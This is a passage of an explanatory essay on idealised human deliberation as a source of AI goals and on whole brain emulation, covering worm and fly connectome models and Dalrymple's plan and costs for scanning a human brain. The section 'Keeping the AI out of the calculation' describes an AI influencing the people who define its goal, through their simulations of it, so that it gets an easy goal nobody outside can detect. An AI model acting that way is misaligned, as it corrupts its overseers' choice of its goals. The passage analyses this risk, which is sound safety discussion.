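The newsletter writer also doubted that people in a safe and familiar setting would judge better than those facing a problem. The journalist Christopher Hitchens called waterboarding an acceptable way to interrogate prisoners, but quickly changed his mind after undergoing it. He must have known beforehand that it was very unpleasant, yet he learned something from the experience that he hadn't learned from descriptions of it. Christiano replied that idealised people can choose any experience they think would improve their views, and Dai added that they can wait until they are ready for it. The newsletter writer accepted this, but noted that someone in comfort might decline to be waterboarded even when their decision depended on knowing what it was like.

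Another reader thought that reflection was dangerous and that instinct guarded against it. A person can reason their way to the theory that killing a whole class of people will bring a golden age, and may hold back only because it feels wrong. Dai answered that instincts cannot be trusted outside the narrow range of situations that formed them, and later suggested using instinct and reasoning to check each other. A sheltered group would have centuries to reason but few occasions to act on its theories, so its members' instincts would have few chances to check their reasoning.

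### How the setting could distort the answer

Christiano introduced his proposal with an informal example lasting 100 years. A commenter on *formalizing value extrapolation* asked what would happen if someone kidnapped a person and put them in a box for life to decide whether to cure a man of cancer. After ten years the prisoner might be mentally ill or give the wrong answer out of spite, and an emulation of the prisoner would do the same.

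Christiano replied that someone with unlimited computing power would probably begin by building an extremely pleasant place to live and a community to share it. The commenter worried that small early choices about the environment could shape all the later ones, and that a person who created an attractive companion to relieve the loneliness might drift into a life of pleasure and put the problem off indefinitely. Another participant said the founder would have to organise a productive society and keep everyone's values from drifting, including the founder's own, and called this "far too hard for one person". Finding companions by simulating whole Earths would also mean creating all the suffering on them, which a moral person would refuse to do. In Dai's version the companions are there from the start, so these tasks fall to the organisers instead of the founder.

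The organisers would also influence the moral conclusion less obviously, through choices that look like technical details. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* points out that someone must decide whose brain to model, at what age to start, what environment to provide and how long to continue. Even deciding whether to include hunger is hard. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, but the capacity to suffer is part of what makes people sympathise with one another.

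These choices would be harmless if long deliberation led everyone to the same answer. Christiano would let the process continue until he expects it to have converged. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* grants that the right values might be clear enough for everyone to recognize eventually, but argues against relying on this. If the deliberators settled on slightly different values, a powerful AI pursuing them might produce a world very unlike the one they should have chosen. A group may also converge because its members have worn one another down rather than because they have found a good argument, so agreement alone does not show that the answer is right.

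In a later discussion of Christiano's approach, one critic worried about bad social pressures inside the group and about people becoming "very twisted" in ways nobody can predict. A defender replied that the deliberators could anticipate and prevent any failure an outsider can foresee, for instance by quarantining part of the process and studying it from outside. The critic was not convinced that they would think of every problem he had thought of, or do so before they had changed themselves. Including many more people would bring in more points of view, but it would also create more opportunities for harmful social pressure. The two nearly agreed that the designers should work out the most important considerations in advance and make sure the deliberators know them.

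### Keeping the AI out of the calculation

Since the AI wants U to be high, it has a motive to influence the people who determine U. It cannot send them a message, because the calculation takes no input. But if they simulate the AI or reason about what it would do, its simulated or predicted behaviour might persuade them to adopt a goal that is easy to satisfy. A commenter on *formalizing value extrapolation* at first thought this was a strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

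Another participant answered that the deliberators should treat the AI like any other dangerous program and not run it. The commenter accepted this, but the rule can only be temporary. Christiano expected the deliberators to let the AI in once they were powerful enough, because they would control it by scoring its conduct, which requires working out what it will do. They would have to recognise when they understood enough to examine the AI without falling under its influence. If they examined the AI too early, it could shape its own goal, and nobody outside could tell.

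### Leaving the work to imaginary researchers

Some critics rejected the whole strategy. One commenter on *formalizing value extrapolation* called it superficial to outsource a problem to "nonexistent human-simulations running on nonexistent hardware", and compared it to fighting global warming by building a city on the moon devoted to the task. Another participant replied that the plan doesn't need such hardware, because the designers could give the goal to an AI that starts on ordinary computers. Christiano favored the strategy because he thought people facing a catastrophe should concentrate on surviving it and leave as much of the philosophy as possible to someone "on a more relaxed schedule".

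The designers must still correctly specify the brain data, the idealised computer, and the way the AI uses the result before they switch the AI on. Christiano worried that the person might then make an ordinary mistake, such as accidentally starting an infinite loop. No answer would ever come out, and nobody would be there to restart the machine. An automatic cut-off could guard against this for calculations that take less than, say, a million years, but he wanted the person to be able to run longer ones eventually.

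The critic who feared that people would become twisted disagreed with Christiano about which work to do now and which to leave to our simulated successors. He argued that we should settle questions about values early and leave the technical ones to them, because we understand the pressures on us now better than those they would face, and we agree more with our own values than with whatever theirs might become. If he is right, idealised deliberators are better suited to the kind of research Salamon wanted from her uploads than to choosing humanity's goals.

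One participant in the 2012 discussion proposed something closer to her plan, in which an early AGI would run a group of uploaded researchers and hand over control when they finished. The deliberation would no longer be hypothetical, and the AGI might wreck the outside world while it waited, since it would not yet know what people valued.

In either form, the result depends on the quality of the brain model, and a small error may not show in the recordings used to define it. Christiano argued that the fragility of minds helps, because a faulty model would soon make bad predictions and the data would rule it out. This works for faults that appear during recording, but not for a fault that appears only after a century of thought, when there is no original left for comparison. A participant in the 2018 discussion warned that idealised people might be worse than real ones, either because the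 predictions of their behaviour were slightly wrong or because they stayed sane for only an hour at a time. He suggested that a good enough first group might build more accurate models of people to replace itself, but its members would have to be sound enough to recognise the improvement.

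## The worm and the fly: what a wiring diagram can reproduce

Worms and flies are much better than people for testing brain models, because researchers can record their neurons, switch single cells on with light, and compare a model with as many living animals as they like. If a connectome were nearly enough to recreate a brain, the first successes should come in animals whose connectomes are complete.

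*C. elegans* is a transparent worm about a millimetre long, with about 300 neurons. It finds food, mates, sleeps, and learns to approach smells that have accompanied a meal. Its first connectome was published in 1986, after 15 years of work, and Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten more since, but nobody has produced a faithful emulation. David Dalrymple, who later proposed uploading people, worked on one and wrote in 2011 that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem was still open in 2020. He gave up the project in 2012. In *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*, a 2025 essay in Asterisk, a researcher still working on the problem counts more than 25 years of failed attempts.

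### What the worm's wiring leaves out

A connectome shows that one neuron has synapses onto another. To predict what the second neuron will do, a modeller also needs each synapse's sign (whether it excites or inhibits) and its strength. Electron microscopes show neither directly. Biologists can infer signs from the genes each cell uses, but many pairs of neurons have the machinery for both excitation and inhibition. *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) estimated the signs from recordings of brain activity because earlier studies contradicted one another about them. For decades the only accurate way to measure a neuron's electrical properties was to attach an electrode to it, which researchers can do for about three neurons at once.

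The worm's neurons also signal to one another outside their synapses. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans*, engineered worms in which a pulse of light activates a chosen neuron while a fluorescent protein shows how the others respond. They held 113 worms still, stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds, and measured the responses of 23,427 pairs, about two-thirds of all the pairs in the head. They then ran simulations based on the connectome to predict the responses to the same stimulation. Directly connected neurons were more likely to respond to each other, but the measured responses often differed from the predictions.

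Part of the difference came from neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that neurons release outside their synapses. Randi and colleagues found many cases in which neuropeptides carried a signal within seconds or less, often between neurons with no direct connection. Biologists had mostly thought of them as slow influences on mood or appetite. Some of these signals were missing in mutant worms that could not release the molecules normally. The measured responses also predicted the worm's spontaneous brain activity better than the wiring did. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm yet includes neuropeptides.

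Modellers also have to combine data from different animals. The 1986 connectome was assembled from five worms, and later comparisons found that up to half of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) notes that the worm's wiring, gene activity and neural recordings came from different individuals, and that the datasets are too small to build a model of the whole worm. Combining such data might eventually produce a model of a typical worm, but it could not reproduce a particular one.

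BAAIWorm, which Chinese researchers published in 2024, is among the most complete models so far. It models 136 of the worm's neurons in great detail, with 14 kinds of ion channel, and connects them to a simulated body with 96 muscles. The virtual worm senses a chemical and zigzags towards it, and its movement changes what it senses. Removing the synapses stops it from moving forward properly, so the network contributes to the behaviour. But the worm can only zigzag forward, and, as *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me* notes, it does not learn.

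The BAAIWorm researchers checked five of their model neurons against electrical recordings. They then adjusted the model's synapses by computer until the correlations between neurons' activity roughly matched those in living worms. The mean squared error was 0.076, so a typical correlation (a number between −1 and 1) was off by about 0.28. Because the researchers adjusted the synapses to produce this match, the match is weak evidence that the synapses are right. Many other settings might fit equally well but make the simulated worm behave differently in a new situation.

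Another team trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without modeling the biology. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, these networks could predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. Extending that to two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

The essay in Asterisk attributes these failures to a shortage of data. The microscopes and fluorescent proteins needed to watch a whole worm brain at work were not ready when the early projects stalled, but they are now. If that is right, the failures are weak evidence about whether emulation is possible, though they do show that wiring alone was not enough for 300 neurons.

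### A fly brain from its wiring

The fruit fly's brain is several hundred times larger than the worm's, yet a much simpler model of it has had more success. In October 2024 a consortium published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of 127,400 of those neurons. The simulation uses the connectome and another program's predictions of which neurotransmitter each neuron releases, which indicate whether the neuron excites or inhibits others.

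Every neuron in their model is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron with the same constants. Let v be its voltage above the resting level, in millivolts, and g the input it is receiving. With time in milliseconds,

dv/dt = (g − v) / 20

dg/dt = −g / 5

In the first equation, v moves towards g and leaks back to zero when the input stops. In the second, each input fades within a few milliseconds. When a neuron fires, g in each neuron it connects to rises by 0.275 for every excitatory synapse between them and falls by the same amount for every inhibitory one. A neuron fires when its v reaches 7, then v returns to zero and the neuron pauses for 2.2 milliseconds. With these values, a resting neuron fires if excitatory signals reach it through about 160 synapses at the same moment. Signals through 100 synapses would fade without making it fire unless more arrived soon afterwards.

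The 0.275 was the only constant Shiu and colleagues chose themselves; they took the others from earlier work. They did not train the model on behaviour. When they activated its sugar-sensing neurons, the signal spread through the network and reached the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. To test whether the real wiring mattered, they randomly shuffled the connection strengths. The motor neuron fired in every run with the true connectome but in only one of 100 shuffled versions.

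They then tested the model on living flies, using light to switch on 106 types of neuron in the feeding region. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly lift its proboscis, and ten did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did. That makes 101 correct predictions out of 106, or 95 per cent. Always predicting no movement would have scored 87 per cent, so the more impressive result is that the model found ten of the 14 active types with only one false alarm.

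The model also led to a discovery about a group of taste neurons that biologists had thought attracted flies to food. In the model, these neurons inhibited feeding. When Shiu and colleagues activated them in real flies offered weak sugar water, the flies became less likely to extend the proboscis. Of the 164 predictions the team could check, 91 per cent held, or 84 per cent without the 106-type test.

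Some of the model's errors probably come from what it leaves out. One cell type that triggers feeding in flies had no effect in the model, probably because it works by silencing another inhibitory neuron. Every neuron in the model is inactive until stimulated, so there was no activity to suppress. Another type seems to depend on neuropeptides, which the model omits. Blocking neuropeptide processing in those cells made flies behave as if the cells had been switched off.

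Schons gives a working definition of a biologically faithful emulation in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. The two models meet different parts of that definition.

| Requirement | BAAIWorm | Shiu and colleagues' fly |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring of all the neurons | 136 of about 300 | 127,400 of about 139,000 |
| Neurons divided into compartments | Yes | No |
| Connections that grow and disappear | No | No |
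| Interacting chemical modulators | No | No |
| A virtual body | Yes | No |

### Giving the fly a body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu now works, connected his model to a simulated fly body. In the company's video, a virtual fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and starts to eat. The announcement, as published in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, credited these behaviours to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes more modest claims.

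The program runs in a loop. Events in the virtual world activate the matching sensory neurons, the brain model calculates a response for 15 milliseconds, and a few of its output neurons direct the body for the next 15. One neuron type sets the walking speed, two others steer, and others start grooming or feeding. A real fly has more than a thousand neurons carrying signals from the brain to the body. Eon's engineers used only a few, and chose by hand how strongly each should affect the body.

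The leg movements come from separate controllers, trained to imitate how flies walk. Eon compares the arrangement to driving a car, where you can predict a lot about where the car will go from the wheel and pedals without knowing how the engine works. In this comparison, the brain model operates the wheel and pedals, and the controllers are the engine. The fly's visual system is also connected, but Eon calls its activity "somewhat 'decorative'" because it has little influence on what the fly does.

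Reports of the demonstration often give its accuracy as 91 per cent. RoboHorizon's *EON Uploaded a Fruit Fly's Brain, and It Actually Works* (2026) attributes this "behavioral accuracy" figure to Eon's founder, Michael Andregg, but Eon's technical account contains no such measurement. The figure matches the share of Shiu and colleagues' 164 predictions that held in 2024, before the model had a body. Those predictions concerned which neurons would respond to a taste or a touch, and what would happen if someone activated or silenced them, so their success rate does not measure how closely the virtual fly's behaviour resembles a real fly's.

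Realistic walking is poor evidence of a realistic brain. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) used a simulation of the worm's connectome to control a fly's body. They connected the body's sensors to the worm's sensory neurons at random and trained an artificial network to convert the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The body walked like a fly, although worms have no legs. Only the added network learned, and the researchers expected that randomly connected neurons would have worked just as well as the worm's.

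Eon's fly differs from the sphinx in one important respect, because its engineers used experiments with real flies to assign particular brain neurons to particular actions. The sphinx therefore does not show that Eon's brain model is irrelevant to when the fly grooms or eats. Eon could help settle that by shuffling the connections and checking whether the virtual fly still finds its food, but its account includes no such test. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says it is unclear whether Eon's model is any more accurate than a random network. Shiu accepts that it is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and would prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

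In September 2026, researchers published better wiring data, a connectome of a male fly's whole central nervous system. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) gives its size as 166,700 neurons and 124.2 million connections. The map includes the nerve cord, which controls the legs, so modellers can begin to replace trained controllers with real circuits. So far, only about 40 per cent of the connections have a proofread neuron at both ends. Within days of publication, hobbyists were using the map to control virtual flies in Minecraft and Doom.

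### How much the wiring explains

Nexithon Technologies concludes from the fly work that wiring explains more of behaviour than most neuroscientists expected, and that the details of single neurons matter less. The shuffling test supports this for feeding. Shiu and colleagues used the same crude physical model for 127,400 neurons, and the connections were still enough to predict which cells trigger feeding. This is good news for uploading, because a scan of dead tissue shows connections better than it shows anything else.

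But Nexithon also writes that Eon did not train its model on fly behaviour, which is true only of the model's brain. The success is narrower than the video suggests. Extending the proboscis towards sugar is close to a reflex. The fly doesn't have to learn it, and the path from taste to muscle is short. The qualities that would make someone worth uploading, such as research skill and good judgement, took decades to learn and involve much of the brain at once.

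No one has tested whether a fly model preserves what is particular to an individual fly. Shiu and colleagues built their model from the brain of one dead fly and checked it against other, living flies. This is a sensible way to learn about flies in general, but it can't show whether the model behaves like the scanned fly. For a first test of uploading, researchers would need to record an animal's habits and what it had learned, scan that animal, and check whether the model kept both.

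### Plasticity and the frozen emulation

None of these models changes with experience. To make one learn, a modeller must add plasticity rules, which specify how activity changes a synapse. Under one common rule, a synapse grows stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. Other rules depend on chemicals released elsewhere in the brain, or on what happened hours earlier.

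Taste aversion is an example of a slow rule. An animal that feels sick a few hours after eating a new food will avoid that food later, but it forms no aversion if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. The taste triggers two chemical processes in certain neurons. Both begin after 15 to 30 minutes, and one ends after about three hours and the other after about eight. These processes probably leave the cells ready to respond to nausea. A researcher who studied the same neurons for a few minutes at a time would miss the rule. Synapses also grow and are pruned over longer periods, which makes the connectome itself out of date.

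A destructive scan cannot show these changes happening, because it captures each synapse only once, after death. A synapse's size reflects its history, but two synapses of the same size may respond differently to the next event. The protein labels used in expansion microscopy would help predict those responses only after researchers had learned from living animals how each protein affects the way synapses change.

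A frozen emulation of a person could understand a question, recognise a face, and use the memories and skills stored in the scanned synapses, if the model was otherwise good. But it could hold a thought only while its neurons kept that thought active, so it could not follow an argument over several pages, remember that an approach had failed an hour ago, or get to know a colleague. Patients with severe amnesia manage better, because many of their synapses still change normally.

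Shulman's method restarts uploads from a saved state, but each upload still needs to form memories during a session. An upload that spends half an hour reading notes has to remember them for the rest of the day. A frozen emulation couldn't do this, so at best its owners could put short questions to a series of fresh copies. It would be no use to Christiano or Dai, whose deliberators are supposed to change their views through reflection.

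Adding the wrong plasticity rules could be worse than adding none. An emulation without them stays as it was scanned, but a small error in a learning rule can accumulate. If a faulty rule made synapses 0.1 per cent too strong each day (an invented figure), they would be about 2.7 times too strong after a thousand days, which would take one day of outside time at a thousandfold speed-up. Real brains have ways of correcting this kind of runaway growth, but the model would have to reproduce those correctly too. An emulation could pass every test in its first week and still become a different person, or stop working, within a few years of experienced time.

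### Byrnes's objection

The uploading roadmap assumed that engineers could copy a brain's parts without understanding the whole. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, argues in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023) that this is much harder than it sounds. He agrees that the first step is to get a human connectome, but he thinks engineers will then have to work out what the brain's circuits are for.

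His main argument is that engineers need to know what a circuit should do in order to fix a simulation of it. When a simulation fails, the cause might be a wrong connection strength, a missing chemical, or something nobody thought to measure. Engineers who know what the circuit should do can keep adjusting the model until it behaves that way. Without that knowledge, they can see that the model doesn't match the data but can't tell how serious the problem is.

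One of Byrnes's examples is a group of neurons that release the hormone oxytocin in bursts every few minutes during breastfeeding. This behaviour is easy to describe, but researchers took decades to reproduce it from the properties of single cells, even though the cells are unusually easy to study and the researchers knew exactly what they were trying to explain. The explanation, published in 2008, involved chemicals released from the branches that normally receive signals. His other examples of odd components include three-way synapses and receptors that can alter a cell in almost any way over almost any length of time. He suspects that the brain may have about as many kinds of strange parts as it has functional circuits, in which case copying the parts saves no work.

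The fly model partly supports him. Shiu and colleagues could trace its failures to silent neurons and missing neuropeptides because they already knew which cells trigger feeding, whereas nobody knows what most circuits in a human brain should do. But they also learned from the model that a group of taste neurons inhibits feeding, which nobody had known to build in. Copying the parts can therefore produce correct behaviour that the makers don't understand, at least in a short neural pathway.

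Byrnes also cites the worm, though he says he does not know the details. When a commenter took the failure to emulate it as a sign that human uploading must be far off, Byrnes pointed out that Dalrymple had worked on emulating the worm and was still hopeful.

In another reply, a commenter proposed avoiding the low-level neuroscience by surrounding a mouse with cameras and sensors and training an artificial network to control a virtual mouse in the same way. A second network would learn to predict the first one's settings from brain scans, so that later mice would need less observation. This might produce a convincing mouse. But, as with the language model trained on a diary, there would be no reason to expect the network to match the original in situations missing from its training, and a team of uploads would constantly face such situations.

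Byrnes wishes he were wrong, because he thinks an upload that nobody understands would be fairly safe. People could run it but could do little to change it. If engineers have to understand the brain first, their knowledge will also let others build altered minds, such as one with ten times as much cortex and a single drive to raise a company's share price. If uploads do come before such brain-like AGI, he expects it to follow within a couple of years. One commenter suggested having an AI reverse-engineer the brain and scramble the resulting upload so that nobody could learn from it, then deleting the AI. That might keep the knowledge from spreading, but it would require a very capable AI that people could already trust, which is what the uploads were supposed to help them build.

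## Dalrymple's plan for scanning a human brain

At a workshop in Oxfordshire in May 2023, more than ten years after he stopped working on the worm, Dalrymple presented a plan for uploading people. He said it was the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. About thirty researchers at the workshop discussed whether brain emulation could arrive in time to make AGI safer. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) gives three conditions for this to work: AGI must not arrive too soon, a concerted effort must be able to speed emulation up considerably, and the effort must not create other serious risks. Dalrymple later discussed his plan in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* with Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI.

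### Learning from small pieces of tissue

Nobody can record all the neurons in a living human brain, so Dalrymple would start with pieces small enough to record completely. Some would be slices of human brain, which laboratories can keep alive for a time after surgeons remove them. Others would be organoids, small clumps of human neural tissue grown from stem cells. An organoid can be thin enough to see through and has no skull in the way, so researchers can stimulate some of its neurons and film how the others respond, as Randi and colleagues did with the worm.

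The researchers would then preserve and slice the tissue and scan it by expansion microscopy, swelling it to 11 times its original size in each direction. They would label its proteins and photograph it with a light-sheet microscope, which illuminates one thin layer at a time. For each piece, they would then have a detailed map of the neurons and a film of their activity when they were alive. They would use many such pairs to train a machine-learning system to turn a map into equations that predict the activity. To test the system, they would give it the map of a new organoid and compare its prediction with the film. Once the predictions were good enough, they would scan a whole human brain and use the system to supply the equations.

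Dalrymple (2023) rejected two other approaches in *Rethinking Uploading Given 10-Year AI Timelines*. He did not think neural dust, a swarm of tiny implanted sensors that report by ultrasound, would be enough on its own, and he ruled out electron microscopy with a stain for fats, which shows the outlines of membranes but not the proteins in them. The host of the later dialogue suggested a shortcut: training a large neural network directly on recordings of brain activity. Dalrymple and Thiergart thought such a network, like other imitations, might fail in new situations. Dalrymple wanted the predictions to follow from the physical structure that produces the activity.

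Organoids are convenient, but they have no behavior to test. The host pointed out that researchers could check whether an uploaded worm remembered how to find food, but with an organoid they could only match patterns of activity. An organoid has no skills or character to lose, so researchers would learn little from a perfect match about whether an upload would keep a person's. Thiergart added that a piece of brain may need signals from the rest of the brain before it behaves normally. One workshop project would have dealt with part of this problem by finding the simplest set of neurons that can hold a memory, uploading it, and testing whether the memory was still there. It came second in the participants' vote and won a grant of $2,000.

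### Why Dalrymple would scan the membranes

A brain contains far more chemistry than any scan could record, so the plan needs a reason to ignore most of it. Dalrymple's reason is speed. People react to what they see in a fraction of a second, and many neurons have to respond one after another in that time. Chemicals spread too slowly to carry such signals far. A molecule takes about

x² / 2D

to diffuse a distance x, where D measures how readily it spreads. For a small molecule in brain tissue, D is roughly 0.5 square micrometres per millisecond (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre). The molecule crosses the 20-nanometre gap at a synapse in less than a microsecond, but it needs about ten seconds to travel a tenth of a millimetre.

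Any fast signal that travels further than a synapse must therefore be electrical. Electrical signals depend on voltage differences, which in tissue exist only across membranes. Dalrymple concludes that fast thought depends entirely on membranes and synapses, and that a scan can ignore things like the chemical marks on DNA.

This is a good argument about reactions, but a research team needs uploads that can do more than react. One commenter on the dialogue objected that the thinking we care about takes more than five minutes, which is long enough for slower changes such as plasticity. Another gave the example of the worm resetting one of its temperature preferences by making new proteins inside a neuron over several hours. Those proteins are not in the membrane, so Dalrymple's scan would not cover them.

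A third commenter imagined uploading a gold medallist, without plasticity, just before the International Mathematical Olympiad, and guessed that the upload would do about as well as the student. The reply was that the student had done most of the learning in months of practice beforehand. An upload of the physicist Edward Witten that could not learn would still know a great deal of string theory, but it could not write groundbreaking papers as the real Witten can. It would also compete with language models, which in 2023 were already good at answering questions from stored knowledge.

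Dalrymple largely conceded the point, saying that any upload made by a process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. Such an upload might still be useful if people can divide hard problems into short, separate tasks, as Ought hoped, but he was very unsure that they can. He also thought that even an upload with working plasticity would not save the world, which was partly why he was no longer pursuing uploading. The plan is therefore mainly a way to get the scan, and the learning rules would have to come from other research.

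### Labelling the proteins

Membranes differ from place to place because of the proteins that span them. These transmembrane proteins turn incoming chemical signals into electrical ones, start and stop the neuron's pulses, and release the chemicals that carry the signal onwards. Dalrymple expects at least dozens of kinds to differ enough in behaviour to matter. The scan would have to measure the amount of each kind over the whole surface of every neuron.

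Dalrymple thought the plan was most likely to fail at membrane proteins, because a microscope can distinguish only a few fluorescent colours at once. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the limit at four to six proteins per pass. He estimated about a 70 per cent chance that membrane proteins would be a blocker, compared with about 30 per cent for glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells.

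One solution is to label a few proteins, photograph them, wash out the labels and repeat with other proteins. The tissue has to survive all the washing. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a team that used this method to identify more than 20 proteins in one piece of mouse brain, aligning the successive images to within 25 to 39 nanometres. That is close to the number of proteins Dalrymple needs, but Zanichelli and colleagues think staining would have to become orders of magnitude faster to do this for a whole brain.

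The other solution is to give each protein a combination of colours. Five dyes would provide 31 combinations, enough to label 31 proteins. But a receptor is so small that the dyes would have to be joined into a single molecule, and Dalrymple, who called chemistry his weakness, was unsure whether this would work. Also, if the microscope cannot separate neighbouring receptors, a red label beside a green one looks the same as a single label that is both.

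Labelling would be much easier if researchers could infer a neuron's proteins from its shape. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has suggested that the human brain has only a few hundred types of neuron, that all synapses of the same type behave in roughly the same way, and that researchers can identify a neuron's type from its shape. Dalrymple doubts this, because he thinks memories are stored largely in the relative numbers of different receptors at each synapse. Two neurons of the same type could then look alike but have learned different things. He allows that the size of a synapse might be enough.

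Researchers have since found some evidence that shape helps predict which molecules are present. LICONN, a method published in 2025, swells brain tissue about sixteenfold, labels all its protein to show its structure, and separately labels a few specific proteins. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, its developers trained a network that accurately predicted the locations of certain synaptic proteins from the structure alone. Those proteins mark where synapses are and what kind they are, but Dalrymple's plan depends on the amounts of many different receptors, which are harder to predict.

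Glia raise a similar problem. According to the Foresight Institute, the neuroscientist Renaud Jolivet said at the workshop that glia make up 80 per cent of the cells in the cortex and that other speakers had overlooked them. Dalrymple answers that whatever glia compute probably also depends on their membrane proteins, and that glia are in the tissue he would scan anyway. The scan might therefore capture them, but scientists would still have to learn what they do, and Sandberg noted that there has been little research on them.

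### What the scan would cost

In the dialogue, Dalrymple worked out the cost of the microscopes. He took the volume of the human brain and spinal cord as 1,400 cubic centimetres and assumed that a light-sheet microscope can image 10,000 cubic micrometres (10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres) of swollen tissue a second.

1,400 cm³ × 11³ ≈ 1.9 m³ of swollen tissue

1.9 m³ ÷ 10⁻¹⁴ m³ per second = 1.9 × 10¹⁴ microscope-seconds

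1.9 × 10¹⁴ ÷ (3.2 × 10⁸ seconds in ten years) ≈ 600,000 microscopes

600,000 × $200,000 = $120 billion

This leaves out research, staff and running costs. At one microscope per square metre, the machines would fill a square almost 800 metres on a side, slightly more than the floor space of Tesla's factory in Nevada. Dalrymple would spread them over 10 to 100 sites, partly to avoid having to hire 100,000 technicians in one city.

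Sandberg pointed out that manufacturers would get better at building the microscopes. If the price falls by a fifth each time the number built doubles, the last of the 600,000 would cost about 1.4 per cent as much as the first. The actual fall would be smaller, because microscope makers have already had a lot of practice. If they had made 1,000 of these machines before the project began (an invented figure) and were charging $200,000 each, the whole order would cost about $22 billion under the same rule.

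X-rays could be cheaper still. A synchrotron is a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays, which pass through thick tissue, so the brain needs to be cut into fewer slices. Dalrymple started from a scanning time of 600 seconds per cubic millimetre and assumed research would make scanning ten times faster. The 1.9 cubic metres of swollen tissue would then take about 3,600 years on one beamline, which he rounded to 3,000. Finishing in ten years would take 300 beamlines at $10 million each, or $3 billion. Without the tenfold improvement, the cost would be over $30 billion.

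That improvement now looks reasonable. Zanichelli and colleagues report that SYNAPSE, a group of Asian and Pacific synchrotrons, has reached one cubic millimetre a minute, the speed Dalrymple assumed, and is aiming for 12. But SYNAPSE images at a resolution of 300 nanometres, which is too coarse to show synapses, and has no plans to go finer. Swelling the tissue before imaging would solve this. Logan Collins, who presented the idea at the workshop, calculates that elevenfold swelling would give an effective resolution of 27 nanometres. The method is so far only a proposal.

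X-rays also show very few labels, so they could replace light microscopes only if researchers can predict a cell's membrane proteins from its shape. To learn how, researchers would still have to label samples from every brain area. The $3 billion and the $120 billion would therefore pay for different kinds of scan.

The 2026 memo's estimate for light microscopy is close to the X-ray estimate. LICONN took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of brain on an ordinary microscope, so one machine would need about 900,000 years for a human brain. Another system, ExA-SPIM, records image points 56 times as fast. Combining the two would reduce the time to about 16,000 microscope-years. Enough machines to finish in a year would cost roughly $4 billion.

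| | Dalrymple, light | Dalrymple, X-rays | 2026 memo, faster light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume to scan | 1,400 cm³ | 1,400 cm³ | 1,200 cm³ |
| Swelling in each direction | 11 times | 11 times | About 16 times |
| Original tissue imaged per machine per second | 7.5 cubic micrometres | 12,500 cubic micrometres | 2,400 cubic micrometres |
| Machine-years | 6 million | About 3,000 | 16,000 |
| Time allowed | 10 years | 10 years | 1 year |
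| Price of a machine | $200,000 | $10 million | $175,000–250,000 |
| Total for machines | $120 billion | $3 billion | About $4 billion |

Almost all the difference between the two light-microscope estimates comes from imaging speed. The microscopes cost about the same, and the volumes differ by only a sixth, but the memo's microscope images brain tissue over 300 times as fast as Dalrymple's. The speed he assumed now looks too pessimistic, since even the slow microscope used for LICONN images nearly six times as much original tissue per second. The memo's estimate is also for a scan that takes only one year. Over Dalrymple's ten years, 1,600 of the memo's microscopes would be enough, at a cost of about $400 million if they lasted that long.

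But nobody has built the microscope that the memo's estimate assumes. ExA-SPIM reaches its speed at a resolution of 250 nanometres across and 750 deep, while tracing dense wiring requires about 20 nanometres. A new lens should improve the resolution to between 50 and 150 nanometres across. The estimate also covers only one pass, and labelling 20 proteins, five at a time, would take four. That would raise the total to about $16 billion, and Dalrymple's own estimate of $120 billion would rise in the same way.

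Other cost estimates vary just as widely. The memo estimates that electron microscopy would cost about $100 billion, and Schons expects the first human connectome to cost about that much by any method at present equipment prices. Robert McIntyre, of the brain-preservation company Nectome, told the Oxfordshire workshop that a scan of every synapse could take a year and cost less than $100 million. Dalrymple thought McIntyre was among those who had given him the $100 billion figure. The low estimates generally assume that engineers can combine the best features of several machines. The workshop's participants gave their top grant, $3,000, to a group that wanted to compare the scanning methods properly.

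### Tracing the neurons

None of these figures includes the work of tracing neurons through the images. One millimetre of nerve fibre crosses 50,000 images if they are 20 nanometres apart, and some fibres run from the top of the brain to the lower spine. If software lost track of a fibre once in every million images (an invented rate), it would make about five mistakes in a fibre ten centimetres long.

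Correcting these mistakes by hand is slow. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail is about one cubic millimetre, from a patient who had surgery for epilepsy. Zanichelli and colleagues say that software identified about 16,000 cells in it and experts needed over 3.5 hours to correct each neuron. The original release included only 104 corrected cells. At that rate, according to the memo, checking a whole human brain would take about 300 billion hours.

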